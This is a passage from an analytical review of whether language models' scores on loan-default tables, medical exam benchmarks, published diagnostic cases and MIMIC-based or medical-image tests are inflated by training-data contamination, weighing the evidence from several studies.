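If Gemma had no skill on the other loans (a = 0.5), an AUC of 0.67 would mean that it recalled 19% of them. Any skill reduces this share. With a = 0.65, recalling 3% of the loans would be enough to produce the same AUC. Widespread recall is therefore implausible, but a little recall could have raised the AUC by 0.02 without anyone noticing. The formula assumes that the model uses what it recalls, since a loan that it has stored but does not connect with the prompt does not inflate its score.

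Gemma could also have scored well by relying on LendingClub's risk grade for each loan, from A to G, which the prompt included. When the researchers estimated how much each column affected the predictions, the grade had the largest effect for all three language models, so their predictions partly reproduced the lender's own assessment. This is not input leakage, because LendingClub sets the grade before the borrower repays or defaults. However, the comparison omits the AUC of the grade alone, which would have been a useful baseline.

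The GPT model in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* had an AUC close to chance on LendingClub loans, so the formula gives a much tighter limit. Apart from sampling error, the model could have used recalled outcomes for at most about 0.5% of the loans. The researchers also combined its forecasts of each loan's return with those of a conventional model, and the best combination gave the GPT forecasts a weight of 1.7%. If the model had remembered many of the loans, its forecasts would have received a far larger weight.

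The bound is looser for Taiwan Credit Card, where Datta and Prahallad reported an AUC of 0.72. The model could have memorized up to 25% of the customers if it had no other skill, but their further experiments give little reason to suspect memorization. The language model caught 47% of defaulters, more than any other single model they tried, and telling it to imitate a classifier made no significant difference. Adding a random forest's predicted probability to the prompt raised the language model's AUC to 0.78, about the same as the random forest's, so the prompt evidently gave it useful ranking information it did not already have.

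Tabula-8B's results on Kaggle tables fit the same pattern. Besides the bank-loan table described earlier, Gorla and Puduppully list a second table about personal loans. The model's accuracy on it was 84.3%, while always naming the most common class would give 89.9%. They recommend treating Kaggle competition data as contaminated unless evidence shows otherwise, but they did not establish whether Tabula-8B had seen these two tables.

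A model that had probably seen a loan table therefore did not necessarily score well on it. One reason may be that most rows of a large table appear only a few times in training data, if at all. Another is that loan records lack names, and names probably let GPT-4 recall the Titanic's passengers. GPT-4's accuracy on the licensed FICO table also barely changed when Bordt and colleagues altered the digits. Still, some of these scores might have been lower without exposure.

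The language models named in these comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models may rank borrowers better and may also recall more of the test data.

### Company ratings and private loans

Exposure is harder to dismiss when the input is text about a named company. In *Forecasting Credit Ratings*, Drinkall, Pierrehumbert and Zohren (2024) asked models to predict whether Standard & Poor's would raise, lower or keep a company's credit rating in the next quarter. The inputs were accounting figures, economic statistics, past ratings and the section of each company's public filings where managers discuss its finances. The conventional models were trained on data from 1994 to 2012, and the test covered 2015 and 2016. About 93% of ratings normally stay the same, but the researchers balanced the three outcomes, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

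| Model | Numbers only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 52.8 | 38.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4 | 49.6 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4 | 34.1 | 48.5 | 38.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.6 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 35.5 | 37.0 | 37.5 |

The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over versions of the task with one to four quarters of history. XGBoost did best overall. It cannot take text as input, so the researchers first converted each filing into scores for 100 topics.

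Drinkall and colleagues did not test for contamination. They note that the filings may have been in the language models' training data, but argue that this would have helped those models more than XGBoost and so strengthens their conclusion. That argument holds for the overall comparison, which the language models lost despite the possible advantage, but not for the text-only comparison, in which GPT-4o beat XGBoost by 11.5 points. Drinkall and colleagues take the text-only result as evidence that language models are good at extracting information from text, but GPT-4o may have identified a company from its filing and used training data about what happened to it next. The test period ended years before GPT-4o's training, and news reports cover many rating changes.

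Its results suggest that such recall was not very reliable. Adding the accounting figures to the filing lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 49.6% to 40.2%, though the extra figures should not have made the company harder to identify. Repeating the test with company names and other identifying details removed, or on rating changes after the training cutoff, would give better evidence about recall.

Private loan records avoid most of this uncertainty. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a Chinese bank's records of 2,460 small-business loans made in 2008 and 2009. ChatGPT rewrote the loan officers' assessments, and the researchers trained other models to predict default from the rewritten texts and the usual borrower data. In most cases, these models predicted default better than models trained on the officers' own words. The improvement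 is unlikely to come from ChatGPT recalling the borrowers, because the bank supplied these private records to the researchers. But only 60 of the borrowers defaulted, so differences between the models depend on very few cases. The study also supports a more limited use of language models than predicting default directly, since ChatGPT only rewrote the assessments.

### An audit with published training lists

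Baesens and colleagues could check for overlap directly because they studied a different type of model, the tabular foundation model. Developers first train such a model on many tables. It then receives labelled and unlabelled rows from another table and predicts the missing labels without changing its parameters. According to their documentation, seven of the nine models in the study were trained only on artificial tables, so their training data cannot have included real borrowers.

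The other two trained on real tables. Real-TabPFN's developers took TabPFNv2, one of the models trained on artificial data, and trained it further on 71 tables from OpenML and Kaggle. TabDPT learned by predicting hidden columns in 123 OpenML tables. Both teams published full lists of their training tables. They also removed tables that overlapped with their own tests, but the remaining tables could still overlap with tests that other people use later. German Credit, for example, was left out of TabDPT's training data only because it was in a collection the developers used for testing.

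Baesens and colleagues compared the lists with their 14 credit-default datasets, two of which were private. They matched tables by name, source, outcome column and size, and found three overlaps, counting shortened copies.

| Dataset | Model | Rows in training copy | Rows in full table | Model's rank among 33 methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | TabDPT | 16,714 | 150,000 | 21st |
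| Taiwan Credit Card | TabDPT | 13,272 | 30,000 | 5th |
| Vehicle Loan | Real-TabPFN | 233,154 | 233,154 | 26th |

The copy of Give Me Some Credit had a generic name, so a search by title would have missed it. This kind of audit is impossible for GPT-4 or any other model whose developer does not disclose its training data.

The row counts may understate TabDPT's exposure. The full Taiwan table contains 6,636 customers who defaulted, and the copy has exactly twice that many rows (13,272). The copy therefore probably contains every defaulter and an equal number of other customers. If so, every pair of a defaulter and a non-defaulter used to calculate the AUC includes at least one customer from the training data.

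Real-TabPFN allows the cleaner comparison, because its parent had the same design but had not trained on Vehicle Loan. The two models' AUCs there were 0.6277 and 0.6279, a difference within the range for the 13 other datasets (−0.0017 to +0.0013). An AUC inflation of 0.01 would have stood out, but one of 0.001 would have been indistinguishable from the usual differences.

TabDPT has no such parent for comparison. Its AUC was 0.0065 above the average method on the two overlapping datasets and 0.0157 above it on the other 12. Inflation would tend to make the margin larger on the overlapping datasets, but two datasets are too few to show a pattern, especially when the model ranked 5th on one and 21st on the other. TabDPT's good result on the Taiwan table could be due to exposure, or the table might suit the model. Baesens and colleagues say that they saw no advantage from the overlaps but cannot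 rule one out.

Overlap also does not explain the study's main result, because the three best models had trained only on artificial tables. The leader, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree method. Its largest relative gain over CatBoost, 5.9%, came on a private dataset, and it lost only on the public Home Credit table. Baesens and colleagues point out that public data could still have influenced the results if developers chose between designs by how well they scored on well-known tables.

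These findings are weak evidence of how much a large language model would gain from the same overlaps. Tabular foundation models have millions of parameters, whereas large language models have billions and can store far more detail. Tabular models also work from the values in a table, not from written descriptions of it, so they cannot recognise a dataset by its name.

### Recalling competition solutions

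A coding agent that builds a credit model may benefit from published solutions even if it doesn't remember any borrowers' records. Entrants in the Home Credit competition shared many ways to compute new columns, such as dividing the yearly payment by the size of the loan. An agent that recalls these methods may do well on Home Credit and also on another lender's data with similar columns. Its competition score would then overstate mainly its ability to devise new columns for an unfamiliar portfolio.

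Tests for copied solutions cover Kaggle competitions in general and do not single out lending. In the code comparison described earlier, *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* flagged a pair of programs only if both its overall overlap and its longest matching passage exceeded the 95th percentile for pairs of human solutions. None of the 924,750 pairs met both conditions. The paper also found that a single attempt at a full solution scored well below the agent's usual process of repeated testing and revision. It treats this as evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised a winning solution should not need feedback. But an agent could have memorised the main idea and still need several attempts to make the program work.

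*MLE-STAR* (2025), which describes another coding agent, checked for borrowed ideas instead of copied code. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the agent's final solutions with 25 top discussion posts from seven competitions. Gemini judged all 75 pairs to be sufficiently different. This check could catch a borrowed method in rewritten code, but it depends on one language model's judgment of similarity, and an agent could also have learned from posts outside the 25.

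*AgentGA* compares agents by running the competing systems on the same underlying model. Both then have the same potential exposure to old solutions, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the agents' design. This does not help with comparisons against human entrants, and *AgentGA* warns that those scores reflect any public knowledge the model already has.

The closest evidence on lending comes from the main experiment of Küken and colleagues, who asked the four language models for new columns and kept only those that improved a LightGBM model's results on validation data. If the language models had memorized especially good formulas for German Credit, the new columns should have helped noticeably. The AUC was 0.767 without them and between 0.769 and 0.775 with them, a gain smaller than the variation of about 0.04 between test splits. On the Australian table, the new columns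 slightly lowered the AUC, from 0.933 to between 0.927 and 0.931. However, each new column could combine at most two existing ones, using a fixed list of 21 operations, so the models could not reproduce a more elaborate published solution.

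## Do high scores on medical exam questions come from having seen the questions?

An exam question usually describes one patient in a few distinctive sentences, and revision sites post it with the answer and an explanation. A row in a loan table is much harder to recognise and appears in far fewer places. Language models also score much higher on medical exams than on loan data, so recall could account for more of their exam scores.

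Researchers rely heavily on four benchmarks. MedQA consists of questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, most of which describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment. MedMCQA's questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, and each usually tests a single fact. In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a published study and answers the study's research question with yes, no or maybe. MedBullets contains cases written for students preparing for the later parts of the American exam, and its questions went online no earlier than April 2022.

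*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 questions from these benchmarks, all of which were public before any of the models came out. The best scores were higher than those of human experts on MedQA (94.7% vs. 87%) and PubMedQA (81.6% vs. 78%), but lower on MedMCQA (83.8% vs. 90%).

Every model scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. MedQA is older and more widely copied, so contamination could explain the difference. But MedBullets covers only the later, more clinical parts of the exam, and its questions may be harder. Nobody has published a human score on MedBullets that could show which explanation is right.

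### Taking away the options

For 12 of the models, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared the usual format with two others. In one, they removed the answer options and asked the model to write its own answer, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether it matched the official one. They excluded PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe, which left 2,576 questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them.

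The table shows seven of the models and the average for all 12. The last two columns give the average number of tokens per question, including the prompt and the model's output, calculated by dividing the paper's token totals by the number of questions. The totals for the usual format include PubMedQA.

| Model | With options (%) | Without options (%) | Fall in points | Tokens with options | Tokens without |
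|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8 | 65.9 | 23.9 | 1,600 | 490 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6 | 60.7 | 28.9 | 2,600 | 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9 | 60.0 | 28.9 | 1,900 | 990 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 30.1 | 32.6 | 1,700 | 390 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3 | 46.5 | 36.8 | 5,700 | 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1 | 48.5 | 37.6 | 1,600 | 180 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8 | 38.8 | 40.0 | 1,800 | 210 |
| Average of 12 | 82.3 | 50.9 | 31.3 | 2,200 | 690 |

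The fall shows how much the models depend on the answer options, but it is not evidence of contamination, because questions the models had never seen would also be harder without the options. Guessing accounts for about 12 of the 31 points. A model that knows the answers to 50.9% of the questions and picks at random among four options for the rest would score 50.9 + 49.1/4 = 63.2%.

Some questions also have more than one right answer once the options are removed. One MedMCQA question asks which of the following is a tool used in gene editing, and the official answer is CRISPR. Without the options, a model could correctly name TALENs, an older gene-editing tool, and the judge would have to mark it wrong because it doesn't match the official answer. MedMCQA contains many short questions of this kind, and it had the largest average fall, 35.6 points, compared with 28.7 on MedQA and 28.4 on MedBullets.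 An outside expert agreed with 49 of 50 of the judge's verdicts, but the expert was a vet, and even a judge that applies the official answers accurately would mark other correct answers wrong.

The models may also have reasoned less. Removing four short options can't cut a prompt by 1,500 tokens, so either the instructions were much shorter or the models wrote much less before answering. The three models whose scores fell most also had the largest proportional cuts in tokens. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, used about 180 tokens per question, including the question itself, which leaves little room for reasoning. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but the two MedGemma models may have done worse because they hardly reasoned.

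Contamination could make a model's score fall either less or more when the answer options are removed. A model that had memorised the answers as text could repeat them without seeing the options, so its score would fall less. If it only vaguely remembered a question, it might recognise the right option but be unable to produce it, and its score would fall more. Measuring the fall on newly written questions as well would show whether exposure makes any difference.

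### Replacing the right option

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*JAMA Network Open*, 2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer to each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether this was now the only correct choice, and 68 questions passed, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. A model that works through the case should be able to reject the other options, but one that matches descriptions to familiar answers should struggle.

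The team tested six models and had each write out its reasoning. PCMED Project's *How Robust are Large Language Models in the Medical Setting?* lists them as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* reports that DeepSeek got 6 of the 68 questions wrong, ChatGPT 18 and Llama 26. Scimex gives these numbers to illustrate a loss of accuracy, so they may count only the additional errors. Either way, the change affected Llama much more than DeepSeek.

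The experiment is weak evidence about contamination. A model that remembered the original answer could notice that it was missing, which would make the altered question easier. The models may instead have learned from thousands of exam questions to choose the best available option even when it fits badly, as people who take exams do. Differences in exposure also seem unlikely to explain DeepSeek-R1's lead over Llama, since MedQA was available to both developers. DeepSeek-R1's training to reason at length before answering is a more plausible explanation.

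Bedi and colleagues set out to test reasoning more than whether models had seen the questions. In PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, Bedi explains that models had struggled with clinical decision support in the team's earlier tests, and that the team suspected these tasks required more than pattern matching. To detect recall, the team would also need to make the same change to new questions, as Opoku and Banahene did when they tested rewording.

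### Working back from the options to the question

Nananukul and Kejriwal designed their third format to detect whether a model had already seen the questions. They showed each model only the four answer options and the type of exam they came from, and asked it to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the model's question tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, on 9.3%.

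A model can succeed without having seen a question, so these rates are less alarming than they look. Suppose the options are gout, pseudogout, septic arthritis and rheumatoid arthritis. Anyone with medical training could guess that the question describes a patient with a painful, swollen joint, and would sometimes guess the right diagnosis too. The prompt also asked for a short question without invented patient details, so a model could succeed without reproducing anything distinctive.

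The paper's supplement supports this explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 120 successful reconstructions, ten from each model, in two separate runs. Both runs rated 107 as inferable from the options and standard textbook knowledge. They rated another 10 as not testing the same thing as the original, so the judge probably should not have counted those as successes. Neither run found a distinctive detail from an original question, although the instruction to leave out patient details made one unlikely to appear.

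Nananukul and Kejriwal also tested memory more directly by giving the models the first half of 180 questions and asking for the rest. Naming the dataset in the prompt barely changed how closely the completions matched the originals, and only 14 of 4,320 completions were nearly word for word. The models had therefore memorised very little of the exact wording, but they could still have learned the answers. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, for example, training on a question's exact wording also raised accuracy on paraphrases of it.

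The results on MedBullets also suggest that the reconstruction test measures something other than exposure. MedBullets is newer than MedQA and has probably been copied less, but the models reconstructed its questions about as often. Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, reconstructed 29.4% of MedBullets questions and 30.3% of MedQA questions.

The success rate on questions the models cannot have seen is missing here, as it is for Reddy and Karmakar's masked options. The main text mentions a control with newly written questions, but the supplement describes using such questions only to check the judge.

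### Are reconstructable questions just easier?

The models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct. With the answer options shown, they averaged 88.4% on these questions and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the options, the gap was 14.5 points (62.9% against 48.4%).

Nananukul and Kejriwal describe this as the memorisation effect roughly doubling, but their supplement warns that this is true only in percentage points. When accuracy is already close to 100%, a gap has little room to grow. The odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, avoid this problem:

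- With options, the odds are 88.4/11.6 = 7.6 on reconstructable questions and 81.0/19.0 = 4.3 on the others, a ratio of about 1.8.
- Without options, they are 62.9/37.1 = 1.7 and 48.4/51.6 = 0.94, again a ratio of about 1.8.

By this measure, the advantage hardly changes when the options disappear.

The advantage may come from some questions being easier, rather than from memory. A question about a classic presentation of a common disease is easy to answer, and its wording is also easy to guess from the answer options. To allow for this, the researchers compared different models on the same question to see whether those that could reconstruct it were more likely to answer it correctly. The odds ratio fell to 1.07 (p = 0.43), so there was no clear difference. Most of the original advantage therefore seems to come from differences between questions.

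However, if a question has been copied so widely that every model trained on it, all the models may benefit equally. Comparing them with each other would then hide the benefit of exposure along with the effect of an easy question. The result is evidence against using successful reconstruction as a sign that a particular model recalled an answer, but it does not show that exposure had no effect.

Nananukul and Kejriwal also found that questions only the larger of two related models answered correctly were 6.5 points less reconstructable than average. They take this as a sign that familiarity with the questions does not explain why larger models do better. But the smaller model got these questions wrong, so they were probably harder than average, and harder questions are more difficult to reconstruct anyway.

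### Most correct answers came from other questions

For every model, the largest group of questions was the one it answered correctly but could not reconstruct. Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 89.6% of all questions correctly. It could reconstruct some of these (25.2% of all questions) but not the rest (64.4%), which made up nearly three quarters of its correct answers.

If the whole advantage on reconstructable questions came from recall, removing it would lower Qwen 3.7 Plus's score by 6.0 points on 26.8% of the test, or 0.268 × 6.0 = 1.6 points overall. The same calculation gives between 0.9 and 1.8 points for the other models. A difference of that size matters to a hospital choosing between the leading models, which are less than two points apart, but it is far too small to explain scores near 90%.

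The calculation may wrongly assume that exposure did not help with the questions a model failed to reconstruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal write in their results that memorisation can account only for questions a model both reconstructed and answered correctly, but they acknowledge in their methods that a failed reconstruction does not prove the question was new to the model. Web pages usually give the question first, then the options and the answer, so a model trained on such a page may recall the answer from the question but be unable to work backwards from the options.

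Another way to check for recall is to look at questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that had memorised the test would repeat its mistakes. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 official answers without showing it the tested models' responses. After a second review, it judged 22 of the answers plainly wrong. On 18 of these questions, none of the 12 models had given the official answer, and on the other four, the four leading models had disagreed with each other. The models had therefore not all learned the published mistake on these 22 questions.

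The audit was not designed to find memorised mistakes, though. If all 12 models had memorised a wrong official answer, the question would count as one they all solved. The audit covered only 60 of the 1,448 questions that all 12 models solved. It found no errors in those 60, but up to about 5% of the 1,448 could still have wrong official answers. Auditing the rest, with doctors checking the disputed cases, would be a cheap and fairly direct test of whether models recall answers to these exams.

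### From exam questions to whole cases

Exam questions give the model all the relevant facts at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A 2026 study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested reasoning with whole cases instead of altered answer options. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, the researchers gave 21 models 29 standard cases in stages, and medical students scored the answers against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

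Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities* reports that all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses earlier on. A model that had memorised the final diagnoses could produce this pattern, but so could one that had never seen the cases, because choosing a diagnosis is easier once the test results are in, and a list of possibilities can be wrong in more ways than a single answer. Comparing the models on old and new cases would help to tell these explanations apart.

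### Microsoft's test on published case reports

Microsoft made that comparison when it tested MAI-DxO, a system in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks for mistakes. The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes long accounts of difficult cases with their final diagnoses.

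The system first receives two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second language model, called the gatekeeper, has the full published case and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2026 that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of these cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials (Microsoft AI, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, 2026). Park (2026) adds in the Korean news report *Better than Doctors* that the test used 304 cases and that physicians without reference materials were right 22% of the time.

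*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the researchers handled possible contamination. The 304 cases appeared between 2017 and 2025. Although the journal keeps them behind a paywall, the researchers accepted that some models might have trained on them. They therefore set aside the newest 56 cases, from 2024 and 2025, and ran no version of the system on them until the design was final. Most of these 56 cases came out after the tested models' training cutoffs.

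If the system had relied on recall, it should have done worse on the newest cases. Nori and colleagues found that it was about as accurate on them as on the 248 older ones, and that the AI systems generally did slightly better on the newest cases than on the full set. They conclude that memorisation does not drive the results.

This is much better evidence than a reconstruction test because it directly compares scores on cases the models could have seen with scores on cases they could not have seen. The test is still small, though, so with accuracy around 80%, the margin of error on the difference between the 56 new and 248 old cases is about 12 points either way. A 5-point inflation of scores on the older cases could easily go unnoticed, especially if the newest cases happened to be a little easier. One caption also describes the new cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but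 this can't be true of all 56, since most but not all of them appeared after the cutoffs.

The step-by-step format does not prevent recall either. One case opens with a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina who has a fever, respiratory failure and a hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) of 56.9%. A model trained on the article might recognise the case from these details alone. MAI-DxO has a mode that diagnoses from the two or three opening sentences without asking any questions. Those sentences leave little to reason from, so if this mode were much more accurate on old cases than on new ones, that would point to recall.

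Recall is still very unlikely to explain the system's lead over the physicians. If MAI-DxO were no better than the physicians with reference materials, who scored 36%, it would need to have memorized 73% of the diagnoses to reach 83% (0.36 + 0.64c = 0.83, where c is the share memorized). Its accuracy would then drop sharply on cases published after the cutoff, but the 2025 study found no such drop.

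The system also did well on more typical patients. It was right on 80% of cases from American emergency departments, while physicians were right on 47%. If those records had never been on the web, recall could not have contributed much to that result.

The 2025 comparison may not apply to later models. Cases from 2024 and 2025 are new to a model with an early 2024 training cutoff, but a model trained in 2026 may have seen all of them. Benchmarks such as LiveMedBench therefore keep adding recent cases.

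The gatekeeper could also have inflated scores through input leakage. It has access to the diagnosis, and when the system orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it had replied that such results were not available, which revealed that the system was on the wrong track. A made-up result could also hint at the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and flagged eight as possible problems, but concluded that none gave the diagnosis away. The doctors in the comparison used the same gatekeeper, so any remaining hints were available to them too.

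The choice of doctors probably matters more to the size of the lead. In the 2025 study, all 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The researchers barred them from using search engines, partly for fear that they would find the published cases. The doctors averaged 20% on the newest cases, and the best scored 41%. The cases included no healthy patients, so the researchers could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the *Science* results also come from a simulation and do not show what would happen to patients. Park reports that Microsoft has since arranged to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

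## Are tests built from patient records and medical images affected too?

Patient records should be less likely than exam questions to end up in a model's training data, because hospitals don't post them on revision sites. Tests built from records are also closer to the work a hospital would give a model. But *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) cites a review of more than 500 studies of language models in medicine, only 5% of which tested the models on real patient data. Studies that use such data often rely on the same few collections.

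### MIMIC and its copies

The best-known collection is MIMIC, which holds records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with names and other identifying details removed. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization*, the notes in the current version, MIMIC-IV, include 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and about 2.3 million radiology reports. PhysioNet, the site that distributes the data, gives access only to researchers who have taken a training course, obtained PhysioNet credentials, and signed an agreement not to share access with anyone.

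Many studies use the same patients from MIMIC. *Dynamic Prediction of Patient Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit* reviewed 36 studies, 21 of which used a version of MIMIC. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* reviewed 21, of which 15 did. Newer tests for language models also come from MIMIC, such as the set of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. A developer who trains a model on MIMIC may therefore contaminate many tests at once.

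MIMIC text can reach developers in several ways despite the rules. Some developers have credentials and train on it openly, as the developers of the medical model Me-LLaMA did. Researchers also print sample records in their papers and send records to commercial models when they test those models. By April 2023, enough users had asked about this that PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told them not to paste records into ChatGPT. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) allows only services that keep no data, but adds that PhysioNet cannot verify what those services do. PhysioNet also requires researchers to publish the code behind their papers. The code contains no patient records, but a model trained on it can learn how the tables are organised and how researchers define the outcomes.

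Open training data does not seem to contain large numbers of raw hospital notes. Jia and colleagues searched three open collections of training text for hospital shorthand such as AVSS ("afebrile, vital signs stable"), which occurs 10,766 times in MIMIC-IV's discharge notes. They estimated that 12 documents used AVSS in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, and none in the other two. If even 1% of the notes had been in Dolma, roughly 100 documents should have used it. Commercial training data may contain more raw notes.

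### Completing radiology reports

*EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV that ended in hospital admission. The model reads the patient's record as it stood at admission and lists the diagnoses. To check whether three models had already seen this data, the researchers cut radiology reports halfway through the findings and asked the models to continue them. They compared each continuation with the real second half and with a random report from the same collection. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of the longest matching run, and how often a continuation matched the real text for at least ten tokens in a row. No continuation matched a random report for that long.

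| Model | Ten-token match, real | Longest run, real | Longest run, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2% | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron-550B | 0.0% | 2.9 | 1.6 |

The random report serves as a control because radiologists use many stock phrases. A model that continues a chest X-ray report with "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" will often match the original report, but it will match many others too. A continuation can be evidence of recall only if it matches the original report better than the random one.

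All three models could have matched the real reports better without having seen them in training. The first half of a report shows which part of the body was scanned and often what was wrong with it, so a sensible continuation should fit the real second half better than it fits a report about someone else. A stricter control would use random reports on the same type of scan, or new reports from a hospital that has never released its data.

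Li, Guo and colleagues conclude only that they cannot exclude exposure for GPT-5.5 and Claude. The longest match was 12 tokens, which a standard template could produce, and they tested these two models on only a few reports. Nemotron's result does not rule out exposure either.

They give two reasons to think contamination did not drive their benchmark results, but neither is very convincing. One is that Nemotron, which showed no sign of recall, was not the weakest model in the benchmark. But it was the weakest of the three they checked, with an F1 score of 0.25, compared with 0.28 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-5.5. The F1 score combines the share of recorded diagnoses a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

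The other reason is that general-purpose models found only 9% to 31% of the diagnoses that the record did not spell out, whereas a model that remembered the patients should have known those too. This would be a good argument if the numbers did not conflict with the paper's main results. In the main results, GPT-5.5 found 77% of all the diagnoses that the record supported and Claude found 83%, but this analysis gives a maximum of 65% even for diagnoses stated in the record. The two analyses must have counted matches differently.

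*BRIDGE* (2025) used a simpler check on a large set of clinical-text tasks, testing whether models could predict just the next five tokens. The risk of contamination appeared low for most tasks but was higher where a model was known to have been trained on the dataset, as Me-LLaMA was on one set of notes about drug side effects. Such checks can therefore detect heavy exposure, though five tokens of clinical text are often easy to guess without it.

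### Questions about medical images

Anyone can download the most popular question-and-answer tests on medical images, and most have been online for years. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) checked three of them for contamination: SLAKE, PathVQA (pathology slides) and VQA-RAD (radiology). They tested four open models that accept images: CheXagent, which specialises in chest X-rays, and the general-purpose InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. They added a medical model, MedGemma, for a fourth benchmark, OmniMedVQA.

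BLIP-2, a general model from 2023 with no documented training on medical questions, served as a control for the text-based tests. If a test also flags BLIP-2, it is probably detecting something other than exposure.

| Test | Positive results | Left after the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark images very similar to published figures | SLAKE | SLAKE, but nearly all showed different patients |
| Model favours the published order of the questions | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
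| The same, on OmniMedVQA | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Questions far more familiar to one model than to the others | 2 of 12 | none |
| Two models find the same 25 questions easiest | one pair of models, on all three benchmarks | none |

The familiarity test is a variant of the token-probability methods described earlier. It takes a model's score on each question and subtracts the median score of the other models. On SLAKE, it flagged CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision, which each exceeded the threshold on about 24% of the questions. The two models also had the same 25 easiest questions, when fewer than one shared question would be expected by chance. In an earlier draft, the researchers took this as a sign that both had trained on the same data. Then they added BLIP-2, which exceeded the threshold about as often and had the same 25 easiest questions.

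The false alarm arose because the method compares each model's score with the median of the other three, and two of the four models, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, had low scores across the whole benchmark. Suppose that on an easy yes-or-no question these two score 10 and the other two score 900. For either high scorer, the other models' scores are 10, 10 and 900, so the median is 10 and the difference is 890. Both high scorers then appear to have memorised the question, even though their scores match. In a simulation with no contamination, the method still flagged about 31% of the questions for every high-scoring model.

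The order test, based on Oren and colleagues' method, flagged LLaVA-OneVision on PathVQA and Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE. BLIP-2 also tested positive on PathVQA, probably because the published file groups questions by slide, so the researchers withdrew that finding. They kept the Qwen2.5-VL result (p = 0.0005, or about 0.014 after correcting for 27 tests) and the five results on OmniMedVQA.

But these surviving results may also be false alarms. In Oren and colleagues' method, the model has to reread the questions in each shuffled order. Xu, Wu and Ryu say they can draw new shuffles using only each question's saved score, without running the model again. Such a test could show that easy questions are bunched together in the file, but not that the model has learned the order of the questions.

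BLIP-2's result on OmniMedVQA adds to this doubt. Its p-value was 1.000, meaning that practically every shuffled order scored higher than the published one. A p-value that high is about as unlikely to occur by chance as one close to zero. The file's order therefore seems to affect the scores even of a model that supposedly never saw the file. The researchers' advice to treat OmniMedVQA as contaminated is still sensible, because the public copy provides the questions as training data.

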